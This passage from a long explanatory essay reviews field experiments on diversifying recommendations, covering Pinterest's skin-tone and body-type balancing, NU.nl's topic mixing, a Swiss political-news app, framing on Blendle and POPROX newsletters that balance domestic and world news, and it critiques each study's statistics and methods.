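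The share of users who saved images from all four ranges rose by about 70 percent. (The study's closing discussion gives 53 percent, which appears to be the logarithmic estimate of 0.5365 misread as a percentage.) Pinterest kept the actual shares confidential, but the published statistics on the model's fit, which depend on how common the outcome was, imply a rise from roughly 0.75 percent of users to 1.3 percent. Most people did not save enough images in four weeks to cover all four ranges, whatever the system showed them.

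### Who saved more

To see whether some users reacted differently from the average, Kumar and colleagues looked at what each person had seen and saved in the three months before the test. They picked out users who were in the top fifth both for the variety of skin tones they had been shown and for the number of deeper-tone images they had saved per image shown. With balanced suggestions, these users saved about 11 percent more images overall. Everyone else saved slightly fewer, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

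The researchers conclude that the old system had hindered people who wanted more varied images. This is plausible and fits the complaints that led to the filter. But they go too far in describing everyone outside the group as preferring lighter skin. A user who would have liked deeper-tone images but rarely saw any could not have been among the fifth of users shown the most variety. The people the old system served worst may therefore be in the wrong group.

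It is also unclear whether Kumar, Silva and Singh planned the comparison in *Inclusive Platform Design* (2025) in advance. They registered the trial in April 2025, two years after it ended, and listed only one primary outcome, the number of images saved. Because users can be divided in many ways, some group will often show a gain by chance. The study reports that the finding holds when users are divided differently, which helps, but a new experiment that named the group beforehand would be more convincing.

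### Did people become more receptive?

The study argues that users were responding to their own preferences and not just to what they were shown. One piece of evidence is that saves per image shown rose significantly for deeper-tone images.

The totals suggest the opposite. If views of deeper-tone images rise by 33 percent and saves by 16 percent, the overall save rate for those images falls by about 13 percent. Even the top of the 95 percent interval for saves, a rise of about 24 percent, is below the 33 percent rise in views. The additional images were saved about half as often as those already there, as one would expect when a system shows lower-ranked images.

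Both statements can be true if the study averaged the rate over lists. For example, suppose the old system produced 100 lists, half with no deeper-tone images and half with eight each. If users save 20 of those 400 images, the overall rate is 5 percent, but the average over all lists is only 2.5 percent if lists without any such images count as zero. If the new system puts six in every list and users save 24 of the 600, the overall rate falls to 4 percent while the average over lists rises from 2.5 to 4 percent, even though no user has become more receptive. The study reports using data on individual lists, but its main text does not explain how it treated lists with nothing to save.

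The researchers also looked at each of the first 20 positions separately and found that saves of deeper-tone images had risen at every one, so the increase did not come only from moving those images to better places on the page. But if the images also appeared more often at each position, saves would rise without any change in taste.

People saved more of the new images than before and about as many images in total, so the falling save rate does not mean that they disliked the new images, and the images these replaced cannot have been much more popular. This supports the case for the default reasonably well, because people accepted a more varied selection while browsing normally, even though their saves of the new images did not rise as much as the number they were shown.

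### Adding body types

The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment tested variety in body shape. By then Pinterest had adopted balanced skin tones for everyone, so both groups had them. One group also got suggestions balanced across four body types, from "lower range" to "upper range". The analysis covers 838,304 users.

| Change with balancing | Skin tone | Body type |
|---|---|---|
| Lists showing all four groups | Tripled | Tripled |
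| Impressions of underrepresented images | +33% | +200% |
| Total saves (95% interval) | +0.5% (−3% to +4%) | +0.1% (−1% to +2%) |
| Saves of underrepresented images | +16% | +68% |
| Entropy of saves | +15% | +37% |

The second test gives firmer evidence that total saves did not fall, because its interval is less than half as wide. It also shows the same gap between what people saw and what they saved. Impressions of larger bodies tripled, while saves of what the study calls diverse body types rose by about two-thirds. If the two categories are the same, saves per impression fell by more than 40 percent.

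The share of users who saved images of all four body types more than doubled. The published statistics imply that this was only about 80 people in the comparison group and 170 in the other, out of about 419,000 each. The increase is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence about the typical user.

Kumar and colleagues say the benefits of balancing several dimensions compound, but this was not tested. Every user already saw balanced skin tones, so the experiment measured what balancing body types added, and no group saw balanced body types alone. It does show that adding a second kind of variety need not make users less willing to accept the first.

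### Nine months after the launch

Pinterest introduced balanced skin tones for all users in these countries in May 2023. Over the following nine months, the researchers collected data on about 800,000 people who had not been in the experiment. They drew a new sample because the original users who were still active by then would have been unusually keen.

Total saves stayed about the same. The variety of what people saved remained well above its level before the launch, but it was lower than among users with balanced suggestions during the experiment. The novelty may have worn off, although the effect had not weakened from week to week during the test. The seasons may also have played a part, since people shop for different clothes in winter. Because everyone was on the new system, there was no control group, and the researchers accept that they cannot separate the effect of balancing from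 the effects of other changes.

Pinterest never removed its balanced suggestions, whereas Spotify did remove its podcast row. The Pinterest data are therefore evidence about whether people keep saving varied images while a service keeps showing them, but not about whether anyone would look for such images if the old system returned.

Users who saved more varied images also tended to log in more often later, even after the researchers adjusted for past activity. This is only a correlation, like the one for Spotify's generalists. The test that Pinterest's engineers described in 2026 is better evidence that variety can have long-term benefits, but it concerned the content of home-feed images, not the people in them.

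### Objections to labeling people by appearance

To balance skin tones, a service first has to sort pictures of people by skin tone, and sorting people this way has an ugly history. *Pinterest Wants to Diversify Your Search Results*, a magazine report on the first version of the tool, describes how the team considered the Von Luschan scale, an old set of color standards for human skin. Defenders of eugenics had used the scale to separate "white" people from others, and German racial hygienists drew on it for forced sterilizations. Candice Morgan, who led Pinterest's inclusion work, was horrified, and the team dropped it.

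They turned instead to the work of Angélica Dass, a Brazilian artist who had photographed hundreds of people and matched their skin to the Pantone colors that printers use. A blond boy and a biracial woman with an afro could have the same shade. Under this approach, a label describes only skin color, not ancestry.

Pinterest balances skin tones because users complained about seeing only white people. Using four ranges of color helps avoid labeling people by race, but it addresses that complaint only roughly. The method could fill a list with tanned models of European descent and still score well. Finer labels would address the complaint better, but they would be more like the racial classification that the team wanted to avoid.

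The software can also misjudge skin tone. Early versions mistook white skin in deep shadow for dark skin, and the engineers had to train it to tell the difference, according to *Pinterest skin tone search filter results feature update*. Such errors affect both the balancing and the measurement of its success, because both rely on the same labels. If the software counted shaded faces as deeper skin tones, the lists would look more varied in the data than on the screen.

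Balancing what users see also raises privacy concerns. When the filter came out, Pinterest promised not to store people's choice of skin tone or use it to select advertisements. Silva and colleagues add that the ranking models are not trained on the labels. Still, Kumar and colleagues grouped users by how often they had saved deeper-tone images. They stress that they inferred preferences, not identities. That is true of their analysis, but a record of such preferences could help someone else guess a user's ethnicity, so users' privacy depends on what a company allows its staff to do with the data.

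The people in the pictures have even less say, since few of them can know that Pinterest has used shape, size and form to identify body types in more than 3.5 billion images. The company's answer is to consult others, and LBB's *Inspiration without judgement* describes how users, experts and advocates help to design the tools. Pinterest later added a filter for hair patterns in response to messages from Black and Brown users who could not find styles for their own hair. This is good evidence that many of those affected want the tools, but it is not permission from the people in the photographs.

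Doing without labels also has drawbacks. The old system had no skin-tone categories in its rules, yet it kept suggesting images with the same skin tones as those users had clicked on. Without labels, Pinterest could not have measured the imbalance or checked whether a remedy worked. The case for labeling is strongest where a service labels only images, uses the labels for little beyond measuring and correcting the imbalance, and lets outsiders check the error rate.

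### Presenters and creators on other services

Other services may match people by appearance without analyzing pictures. In February 2020 Marc Faddoul, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that when he followed someone on TikTok, the app suggested other accounts whose owners looked much like that person. Faddoul (2020) wrote that the resemblance extended to hairstyle, age, body type and visible disabilities. BuzzFeed News' *TikTok's Algorithm Shows Unintentional Racial Bias, Researcher Finds* (2020) describes a similar test with a new account. After the reporters followed a woman who wore a hijab, the app recommended other women in hijabs.

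TikTok replied that it could not reproduce the results and that its suggestions depended only on whom people followed. If many followers of one account also follow another, the app suggests the second to anyone who follows the first. Faddoul pointed out that this can have the same effect as matching faces, because it repeats any bias in people's choices. If the most popular creators are white and their followers mostly follow other white creators, newcomers of color will find it harder to get recommended.

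Faddoul called his test casual, and systematic audits of the question are hard to find. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) used automated accounts to test what influences the app's video recommendations. Following an account had the strongest influence, ahead of liking videos and watching them for longer. This makes Faddoul's concern more pressing, but Boeker and Urman did not test whether the appearance of creators affects recommendations. An old audit also may not describe the app today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies and found that their results were hard to reproduce and soon out of date.

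No video or podcast service appears to have published an experiment that balanced its presenters or creators the way Pinterest balanced its models. The closest case is LinkedIn, which changed its search tool for recruiters so that the results represented men and women better. However, LinkedIn's experience may not apply to video or podcasts, because recruiters are filling a job, while audiences choose people they enjoy watching or listening to.

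Pinterest's results may not carry over to presenters. Someone looking for a dress can ignore the model, but podcast listeners often come for the host, so replacing familiar hosts could reduce listening more than replacing models reduced saves. Labeling presenters would also be harder to defend, because each label would apply to a named person whose income might depend on it. But the possible benefit is also greater. The argument for differently situated speakers depends on people talking about their own lives, which presenters can do, whereas a photograph of a dress reveals almost nothing about the life of the woman wearing it.

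## Mixing topics at NU.nl and viewpoints in a Swiss news app

Editors at the Dutch news site NU.nl feared that personalization would show readers fewer topics and leave them unaware of much of the day's news. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes the remedies the site tried.

On the homepage of NU.nl, which is free to read, editors choose the first eight stories and a recommender fills the next five places. The recommender also fills five places further down and a 20-article page called "For you" in the app. It considers only articles from the past day, usually 150 to 300, and ranks them by how closely they resemble what the reader has opened before. Since every reader still gets the editors' main stories, the remedies changed only the default selection below them.

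### Two ways to mix a list

One remedy, called round-robin, takes one article from each topic in turn and skips any topic that has run out. It works like Pinterest's simplest method, but with topics in place of skin tones. Suppose a reader's ranked list begins with ten sports articles, then three on politics, two more on sports and one on the economy. With six places to fill, the reader gets sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports, so the economy article moves from sixteenth place to third.

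The other remedy ignores topic labels and compares the articles themselves. A language model called BERT turns each article's title and text into a list of 512 numbers, and articles with similar content get similar numbers. The cosine, which the Spotify study used to compare listeners, then gives the similarity of any two articles. Averaged over all the pairs in a list of *n* articles, this is the intra-list similarity:

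ILS = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) Σ sim(*i*, *j*)

where the sum counts each pair once. A lower value means a more varied list.

To reduce it, the system starts with twice as many top-ranked articles as it needs. It adds up each article's similarity to all the others, removes the article with the highest total, recalculates the totals and repeats until the right number remain. The table shows a made-up case with four candidates for two places, listed from most to least relevant.

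| Article | Match report | Player ratings | Transfer rumor | Interest rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Player ratings | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Transfer rumor | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Interest rates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |

The match report has the highest total similarity to the other articles, so it is removed first. The totals are then 0.6 for the player ratings, 0.7 for the transfer rumor and 0.3 for the article on interest rates, so the rumor is removed next. The reader gets the player ratings and the article on interest rates, and the intra-list similarity falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

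In this example the system dropped the reader's best match. Once an article is among the candidates, its relevance no longer affects whether it is kept, whereas Pinterest's determinantal point process weighs appeal at every step. NU.nl reduced this problem by keeping the pool of candidates small. The remaining articles also stay in their original order, so a football fan still sees football first.

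### What readers clicked

For two weeks in January 2025, NU.nl randomly divided its readers into four equal groups. One got unmixed lists, one got topics in turn, and two got the removal method. One version of that method used BERT, and the other compared articles by their words, giving more weight to words that are rare on the site.

| Method | Click-through rate | Average similarity within a list | Most common number of topics in the top five |
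|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
| Topics in turn | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Removal by BERT | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Removal by word frequencies | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |

By these totals, taking topics in turn reduced the click-through rate by 7.5 percent, and removal by BERT raised it by 2.6 percent. Verachtert and colleagues report a loss of 5.84 percent from taking topics in turn because they averaged the hourly differences between the groups, so a quiet hour at night counts as much as a busy one. For the same reason, they report a 37 percent fall in similarity under BERT, while the rounded totals give 35 percent.

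Taking topics in turn probably reduced clicks because NU.nl has only six topics, and two of them are "Other" and a section of games and reader questions. A list of five items usually had to include five topics, whether or not the reader cared about them. The method also did little for variety within a topic, since the second sports article could be about the same match as the first. Articles from different topics could even be about the same celebrity.

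The clicks support this explanation. Sports made up about the same share of the articles readers saw whether the system took topics in turn or removed articles based on word frequencies, but the share of clicks that went to sports differed substantially. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that taking topics in turn showed sports to everyone, while removal showed it mostly to people who follow it.

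The BERT removal method may have increased clicks by clearing out near-duplicates. Someone who wants to read about last night's match will probably open only one report, so recommending four more wastes four slots. With this method, NU.nl recommended fewer articles from its "General" section, but that section's share of clicks rose.

The small pool may also explain why NU.nl avoided losses like pass Culture's. NU.nl chose five articles from the ten best matches, while pass Culture chose from the best 1,000, which could include items much further from a user's tastes.

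The experiment does not show that anyone read more widely. Its figures on clicks by topic combine all readers, and the Spotify test showed that an audience as a whole can become more varied while its individual members become less so.

### Variety that readers did not notice

In March 2025, Verachtert and colleagues asked readers of the "For you" page whether its articles offered "a rich variety" and were relevant to them. All readers got lists mixed by the BERT method in the first week and unmixed lists in the second. About 1.5 percent of those asked responded, 182 people in the first week and 184 in the second.

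Readers rated the mixed lists as more relevant (3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.38) but slightly less varied (3.48, compared with 3.67). The difference in variety ratings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). A note to the paper's table of results gives the *p*-value as 0.95, which does not fit the reported test statistic. The two versions ran in different weeks, so a change in the news could have affected both ratings, although the editors recorded no major events. The survey gives no sign that readers noticed the added variety.

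Verachtert and colleagues think that people notice a change of topic more than a change of content within a topic. By their measure, the lists were also fairly varied to begin with, since their average similarity was 0.17 and identical articles would score 1. Readers could not compare the mixed list side by side with an unmixed one. A list may also seem less varied to someone because more of it interests them.

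Two experiments in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium suggest that some kinds of variety are easier to see than others. In *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?*, 208 adults noticed when news content had a high variety of viewpoints, but not when the variety was low. *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* found that readers notice variety in the people who appear in an article more easily than variety in the opinions. If this is also true of feeds, readers are poor judges of what their own feed leaves out, and a service that relied on complaints would hear about a lack of variety in the people before a lack of variety in the opinions.

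### Topics and viewpoints

Topic variety measures whether readers get news beyond their usual subjects. A football fan who sees an article on interest rates at least has a chance to learn that they have gone up. But topic variety doesn't measure whether readers see more than one opinion on any subject. Articles on sport, housing, crime, tax and television could all come from writers who vote for the same party, and five politicians arguing over one housing bill would count as a single topic.

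Comparing texts does not solve this problem and could make it worse. Columns for and against a bill mention the same minister, sums of money and deadline, so the software may treat them as near-duplicates and remove one. NU.nl did not test for this, and the risk would be greater on a site with more opinion pieces.

Losing one of those columns is a serious fault under the deliberative view of democracy, which values debate between citizens who disagree. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), a proposal for measuring variety in news by democratic standards, proposes that a recommender built on this view should show readers perspectives they have not considered. To do that, the system needs some information about each article's viewpoint.

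### Political variety in a Swiss app

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), Heitz, Lischka and colleagues estimated the political position of articles from the politics of the people who liked them. They built an app that collected news from six German-language Swiss outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each article came from. Participants first answered more than 20 questions on issues such as the minimum wage and the retirement age. Their answers placed them on two scales from −1 to +1, one from left to right and one from conservative to liberal.

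Each article's score was a weighted average of the scores of people who had read it for more than ten seconds. Liking an article for its political content tripled a reader's weight, disliking it for that reason reduced the weight to zero, and saving it for later doubled the weight. Suppose that, on the left-right scale, a reader at −0.6 likes an article, one at −0.4 does not react, and one at +0.5 dislikes it. The article's score is then

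(3 × (−0.6) + 1 × (−0.4) + 0 × 0.5) / (3 + 1 + 0) = −0.55

which puts it clearly on the left. The real system waited until at least five people had read an article.

This avoids asking experts or software to judge an article's politics, but it labels the article by who likes it rather than by what it says. If conservatives like a report on cattle farming, it counts as conservative. Heitz and colleagues read 100 articles to check the labels and found that most fit. Articles labelled conservative right, for instance, criticized immigration or supported Donald Trump. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from the same research group that instead uses an article's tone and the parties it mentions. The group tested this system on stored click data but not with readers.

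Participants used the app for five weeks. A control group of 88 saw the newest articles first, and the scores came from what they read. A narrow group of 35 got articles that matched their own politics, and a diverse group of 28 got articles from the whole spectrum. The diverse lists still leaned toward the reader's own politics. On the left-right scale, before the app combined it with the other scale, the target list for a far-left reader had 13 of 22 articles from left of center, 4 from the center and 5 from the right.

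The groups differed in what they read as well as in what they were shown. The average distance between a reader's score and the scores of the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the control group and 0.43 in the diverse group. The control group, which saw a plain list of the newest articles from six outlets, was already closer to the diverse group than to the narrow one.

### Use of the app and tolerance

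Heitz and colleagues found no significant differences in how much the three groups used the app. But the groups were small, and people's use ranged from under an hour to 68 hours, with an average of 6.7. A difference between the diverse and narrow groups would therefore have had to reach about four hours to be significant.

The choice of participants also makes the result hard to interpret. Of the 265 people recruited, the analysis kept the 151 who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles. Anyone who disliked the diverse lists enough to stop reading would have dropped out of the comparison. Heitz and colleagues assigned a fifth of participants to each of the two smaller groups. If they counted all the recruits, each group started with about 53 people, of whom 35 in the narrow group and 28 in the diverse group passed the threshold. Chance could explain the difference,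 but a publisher should worry that the diverse lists may have led more people to stop reading.

After the five weeks, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views." Heitz and colleagues report greater tolerance in the diverse group than in the control group, especially among conservatives. Using a statistical model that lets the effect vary with a person's politics, they estimate that the diverse lists raised the rating by 1.4 points on a five-point scale for the most conservative participants.

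For the most liberal, the same model implies a loss of 1.1 points. The paper describes this as a smaller increase for liberals, but its coefficients imply that the effect turns negative slightly to the liberal side of the midpoint. Few of the 28 participants can have been at either extreme, so neither figure is reliable. The study also measured tolerance with a single question, asked only at the end, so it cannot show whether anyone's tolerance changed. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that diverse lists make people more tolerant.

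As at NU.nl, users did not notice the variety. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether the app covered multiple political opinions and whether it fit their own. Heitz and colleagues suggest that this may have prevented a backlash, since people have less reason to resist if they do not know that a system is steering them toward opposing views.

### Larger tests of political balance

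Later studies with more participants are less hopeful. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tried working news recommenders on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. In both countries, a recommender that favored the reader's own politics pushed moderates toward more polarized positions on the issues. This is some of the better evidence that a political filter bubble can change people's opinions.

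In Germany they also measured affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other side. Compared with a random selection of news, a balanced recommender narrowed the gap among moderates but widened it among people with extreme views. We would expect this from Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers.

Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) varied how many alternative voices appeared in the news that 715 people read, and how strongly the language urged them to act. They report in *It ain't easy* that the variety had at best very small effects on tolerance, policy support and political participation, and that extreme variety may have made readers less satisfied. People took part only once, so the experiment does not rule out effects that build up over weeks.

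A longer field experiment took place before the 2022 state election in Lower Saxony, Germany. According to the University of Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News*, participants used a news app for the four weeks up to election day and were randomly assigned one of three news selections. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2023) found in *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* that people who saw more about small parties knew more about those parties' candidates. Meyer, Kunert and colleagues report that the recommendations did not change how people voted. Teaching people about candidates seems a more realistic goal for a varied feed than changing their political outlook.

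### Mixing the ways a story is told

Political labels miss many disagreements. Two left-wing columnists may both deplore a housing shortage, but one blames investors and wants rent controls, while the other blames planning rules and wants more building. Researchers call this a difference in framing. Writers frame an issue by selecting some aspects of it, and so define the problem, identify its causes, judge it morally and suggest a remedy.

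Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) turned these four parts into a measure in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*. Journalists told them that opinion pieces tend to state the problem at the start, discuss causes in the middle and propose remedies at the end. Their software therefore compares the openings of two articles by topic, the middle paragraphs by subject and tone, and any suggestions in the closing paragraphs by subject. It then re-ranks articles on one issue by choosing those that differ most from the ones already chosen.

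They tried this for two weeks on Blendle, a Dutch service that sells articles from many publishers, with 2,076 readers who often followed recommendations. Below each of 24 articles, most of them about the coronavirus, half the readers saw three recommendations chosen for relevance. The others saw three chosen only for their different framing. The relevant set got 31 clicks for every 100 readers who finished an article, and the varied set got 25.

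Mulder and colleagues conclude that reading behavior was largely comparable, since readers in both groups finished and favorited the recommended articles about as often. But clicks fell by about a fifth, from 31 to 25, and the drop was statistically significant. The test used the most extreme setting, which ignored relevance among articles on the issue, so a milder mix might have lost fewer clicks.

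It is also uncertain how much the viewpoints varied. The score Mulder and colleagues used to check this rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but it compares topics and sections, and it uses the same topic model as the method it was supposed to test. They did not ask readers whether the articles expressed different views. In their trials on stored articles, more variety in framing also meant fewer publishers, because the software kept picking the same unusual articles. Greater variety in viewpoints can therefore come with less variety in publishers. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) uses a broader set of 15 frames, but tests it only on records of past clicks.

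In the varied group on Blendle, articles with more hearts from other readers got more clicks, but the hearts could have marked better articles. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* by assigning popularity at random. In March and September 2026, they asked 370 Americans to choose one of ten articles about the same event, and to do this for four issues. Each list had two articles from each of five political positions, from far left to far right. The lists hid the outlets but labeled every article as left, center or right.

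The 204 people in the September test also saw invented like and share counts. Articles with the most likes got 21 percent of the clicks, and those with the fewest got 7 percent. The article at the top of the list got 18 percent, and the one at the bottom got 8 percent. Likes predicted choices better than politics did, and on immigration an article's political position made no detectable difference. The participants were paid and made only a few quick choices, so they may care more about politics when they read for themselves. Still, a service that includes every viewpoint can leave some with few readers by placing them last. NU.nl's removal method tends to leave the articles furthest from a reader's habits in that position.

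Rewording headlines could also make readers more receptive across party lines, according to *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), for which researchers had a language model rewrite ten opinion headlines from the liberal American broadcaster MSNBC. But 38 percent of the people who checked the more thorough rewrites thought the model had added, removed or changed factual claims. A reader won over by such a headline may therefore not have seen the opposing view as its author expressed it.

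## Moving stories up the list or rewriting them

A story outside a reader's habits may go unread because it sits too far down the list, or because the headline seems irrelevant to that reader. Moving the story up deals with the first problem, and rewriting it might deal with the second. Researchers tried both in two field experiments, in Britain in 2023 and in the United States in 2025.

Both build on *Nudging towards news diversity* (2024), a framework by the communication researcher Nicolas Mattis and three colleagues. They reviewed existing tools and theories of how people select news, and proposed five "diversity nudges" to get people to read varied news, not just receive it. They also considered when and for whom such nudges might backfire, and argued that services should be open about how their algorithms work. The framework separates algorithmic nudges, which change the stories on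 offer or their order, from presentation nudges, which change how a story looks or reads.

Moving a story up changes the default, while a rewritten preview is closer to a suggestion.

### Environmental news in a British app

In *Nudges for news recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) tested both moving environmental news stories up the list and rewriting them, in a seven-day experiment with a phone app. According to the study's data archive (Mattis, 2024), 502 people completed the experiment.

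*IDEA*, a 2024 paper on the data by Heitz, Mattis and colleagues, describes the setup. In November and December 2023, the app offered each person 26 articles a day from the BBC, The Guardian and four other British outlets. The first and fifth places held an environmental article and the previous day's most popular article, and random articles on twelve topics filled the other 24. Two of the four groups saw the environmental article first and the popular one fifth, and the other two saw the reverse. Within each pair, one group got the original environmental article and the other got a version that software had rewritten in simpler language.

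Putting the environmental article at the top and visually highlighting it led more people to open it, spend more time reading it, and recall more of it. Simplifying its text had no significant effect on any of these. Neither change made people less satisfied with the app, even though promoting the environmental article pushed the most popular story down to fifth place.

Mattis's dissertation, *Nudging News Engagement* (2025), describes the effects in his experiments as relatively small, and gives the example of a reader being 1.5 times as likely to click on a nudged article. People in the British study opened about 6 of their 26 articles a day, or 23 percent. An effect of that size would raise an average article's chance of being opened to about 35 percent, which is a useful gain for one story, but most readers would still skip it.

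The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues points to an effect of about the same size. They estimate that swapping the bottom article in a list of ten with the top one typically raises the lower article's chance of a click by 141 to 162 percent. Their model multiplies the chance by a fixed factor for each place gained, which works out at about 1.11, so moving from fifth to first multiplies it by about 1.5. The close match is partly luck, since picking one article from ten is unlike browsing 26. On climate change, the topic nearest to the British one, they found no significant effect of position, though that test had only 332 choices.

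The British experiment cannot separate the effect of position from that of highlighting. The payment rules may also have led more people to open the top article. Participants had to read for at least five minutes a day to earn their £15, and a typical article took four to five minutes, so someone in a hurry could nearly meet the requirement by opening whatever came first. The better recall may mean only that more people had opened the article. The participants were also volunteers who, on average, had a college degree and a strong interest in politics. People who open a news app for half a minute might behave differently.

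### Why simpler text may have failed

Readers choose from what they see in the list, which includes the headline but not the article's text, so making the text easier can't attract clicks from people who haven't opened the article. *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) reports on more than 30,000 field experiments by The Washington Post and the website Upworthy, in which readers preferred headlines with common words and simple sentences. That many experiments can also detect effects too small to show up among 502 people.

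Mattis and colleagues also found no sign that simpler text helped those who opened the article remember more of it. Many of their well-educated participants may not have needed the help.

VU Amsterdam's *Smart nudges in digital news environments can direct news consumption* (2025), a summary of Mattis's research, says that the arrangement of articles had a particularly strong effect on what people selected. Other nudges worked best when they responded to a person's preferences. In the British app, everyone who got simplified articles got the same versions, whereas the American experiment used previews written for each reader.

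### Balancing domestic and world news

In *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (2026), Sun, Zent and colleagues used POPROX, a research platform that emails American readers a personalized daily newsletter of Associated Press (AP) stories. From May 18 to June 22, 2025, they randomly divided 120 readers into three groups of 40 and changed how the system chose the top ten stories in each newsletter.

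All three groups got newsletters calibrated by topic. Calibrating a list means matching its make-up to a target, in this case the topics of the reader's past clicks. If those clicks were 80 percent sports and 20 percent politics, about eight of the ten stories should be about sports and two about politics. On its own, this preserves the reader's habits. For two of the groups, Sun and colleagues added a second target that was the same for every reader, the balance of domestic and world news in everything the AP published that day. A sports fan in these groups would still get mostly sports, but more of it from abroad.

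They measured the distance between a list and its target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is a category's share of the target, *q* is its share of the list, and the sum runs over all the categories. The result is 0 when the list's shares match the target's, and it grows as they differ more. The table shows examples for a day when half the AP's stories are domestic and half are world news.

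| Domestic and world news in the list | Domestic term | World term | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.09 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.24 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.46 | 0.22 |

The 80 to 20 list is three times as far from an even split as the 60 to 40 list, but its divergence is about eleven times as high. A penalty based on this measure is therefore light for small imbalances and disproportionately heavy for large ones.

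The system fills the newsletter one story at a time. At each step it adds the story with the highest value of

0.15 × interest − 0.6 × KL(place) − 0.25 × KL(topic)

where interest is the recommender's prediction of how much the story will appeal to the reader, and the two divergences describe the list with that story added. Sun and colleagues chose the weights by trying 60 random combinations on the readers' earlier clicks.

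Suppose the newsletter already has three domestic stories and one from abroad, predicted interest runs from 0 to 1, and the two candidates for fifth place affect the topic balance equally. A domestic story with an interest of 0.9 would make the list 80% domestic and 20% foreign, and would score 0.15 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0. A world story with an interest of 0.5 would make the list 60% domestic and 40% foreign, and would score 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.06, so it gets the place. The domestic story would get it only if its predicted interest were about 0.8 higher than the world story's. With these weights, the story that improves the balance is therefore nearly always chosen when a list is this lopsided.

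### What the newsletters contained and what readers clicked

Sun and colleagues calculated the divergence between the AP's mix of domestic and world news and the mix a reader had received, or clicked, since the experiment began.

| Newsletter | Divergence of the stories sent | Divergence of the stories clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by topic only | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Domestic and world news also balanced | 97% lower | 93% lower |
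| Balanced, with rewritten previews | 92% lower | 92% lower |

Balancing was a clear improvement, but the percentages make the change look larger than it was, because the newsletters calibrated only by topic were not very lopsided. If the AP's supply had been half domestic and half world news, divergences of 0.06 and 0.10 would mean that the stories sent were split about 67 to 33 and the clicks about 71 to 29. After balancing, the splits would be about 53 to 47 for stories and 56 to 44 for clicks.

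A reader who picks stories without noticing where they come from will click on more world news if the list has more of it. The result therefore shows that readers did not avoid the added world news, but not that they became more interested in it. Even so, clicks kept pace with the list better than on Pinterest, where saves of deeper-tone images rose only half as much as views of them.

Readers stuck more closely to their usual topics when the news came from more varied places. With topic calibration alone, a rise of one standard deviation in a reader's past interest in a story's topic raised the odds of a click by 22 percent. With balanced newsletters and no rewriting, the estimates imply an increase of about 56 percent. A football fan might read about a match in Argentina but skip an election there. If so, readers accepted more variety in where stories came from but became choosier about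 their topics.

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how likely readers were to click, but their experiment was too small to rule out a large one. They estimate that balancing multiplied the odds of a click by 1.5, with a *p*-value of 0.36. Those two figures imply a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 3.6, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of more than a third to a tripling. (The paper gives the same *p*-value for the group with rewritten previews, whose odds ratio was 1.03, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

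The analysis also covers only the 67 people who clicked on at least one story. The other 53 clicked on nothing in five weeks, and if a balanced newsletter discouraged some of them from clicking at all, that effect wouldn't appear in the comparison. POPROX doesn't record whether people open its emails, so nobody knows how many newsletters went unread.

A story about three places lower in the newsletter had 24 percent lower odds of being clicked, or roughly 10 percent lower for each place. This is close to the estimate from D'Ignazi and colleagues, who assigned positions at random. The newsletter's order was not random, though Sun and colleagues adjusted for the reader's past interests.

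### Previews written for one reader

Readers in the third group got balanced newsletters in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini had rewritten headlines and short descriptions, but only for stories that would not have made the top ten without the balancing. The aim was to show readers why an unfamiliar story might interest them, which fits Pollock's argument about bubbles.

For each of these stories, the system looked for a similar one among those the reader had clicked on before. Like NU.nl, it compared the texts by cosine similarity. If the similarity was above 0.4, the model wrote a preview that linked the new story to the old one. Someone who had read about floods in Texas might see a preview of a story about floods in Bangladesh that mentioned the Texas floods. If no earlier story was similar enough, the model linked the new story to the reader's three favorite topics instead.

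Rewriting had no detectable effect on the balance of what people clicked or on how much they clicked. One reason may be that few previews linked to an earlier story. Of the 5,362 stories sent to this group, 10 percent had such a link, 32 percent had a preview based on favorite topics, and 58 percent kept their original wording.

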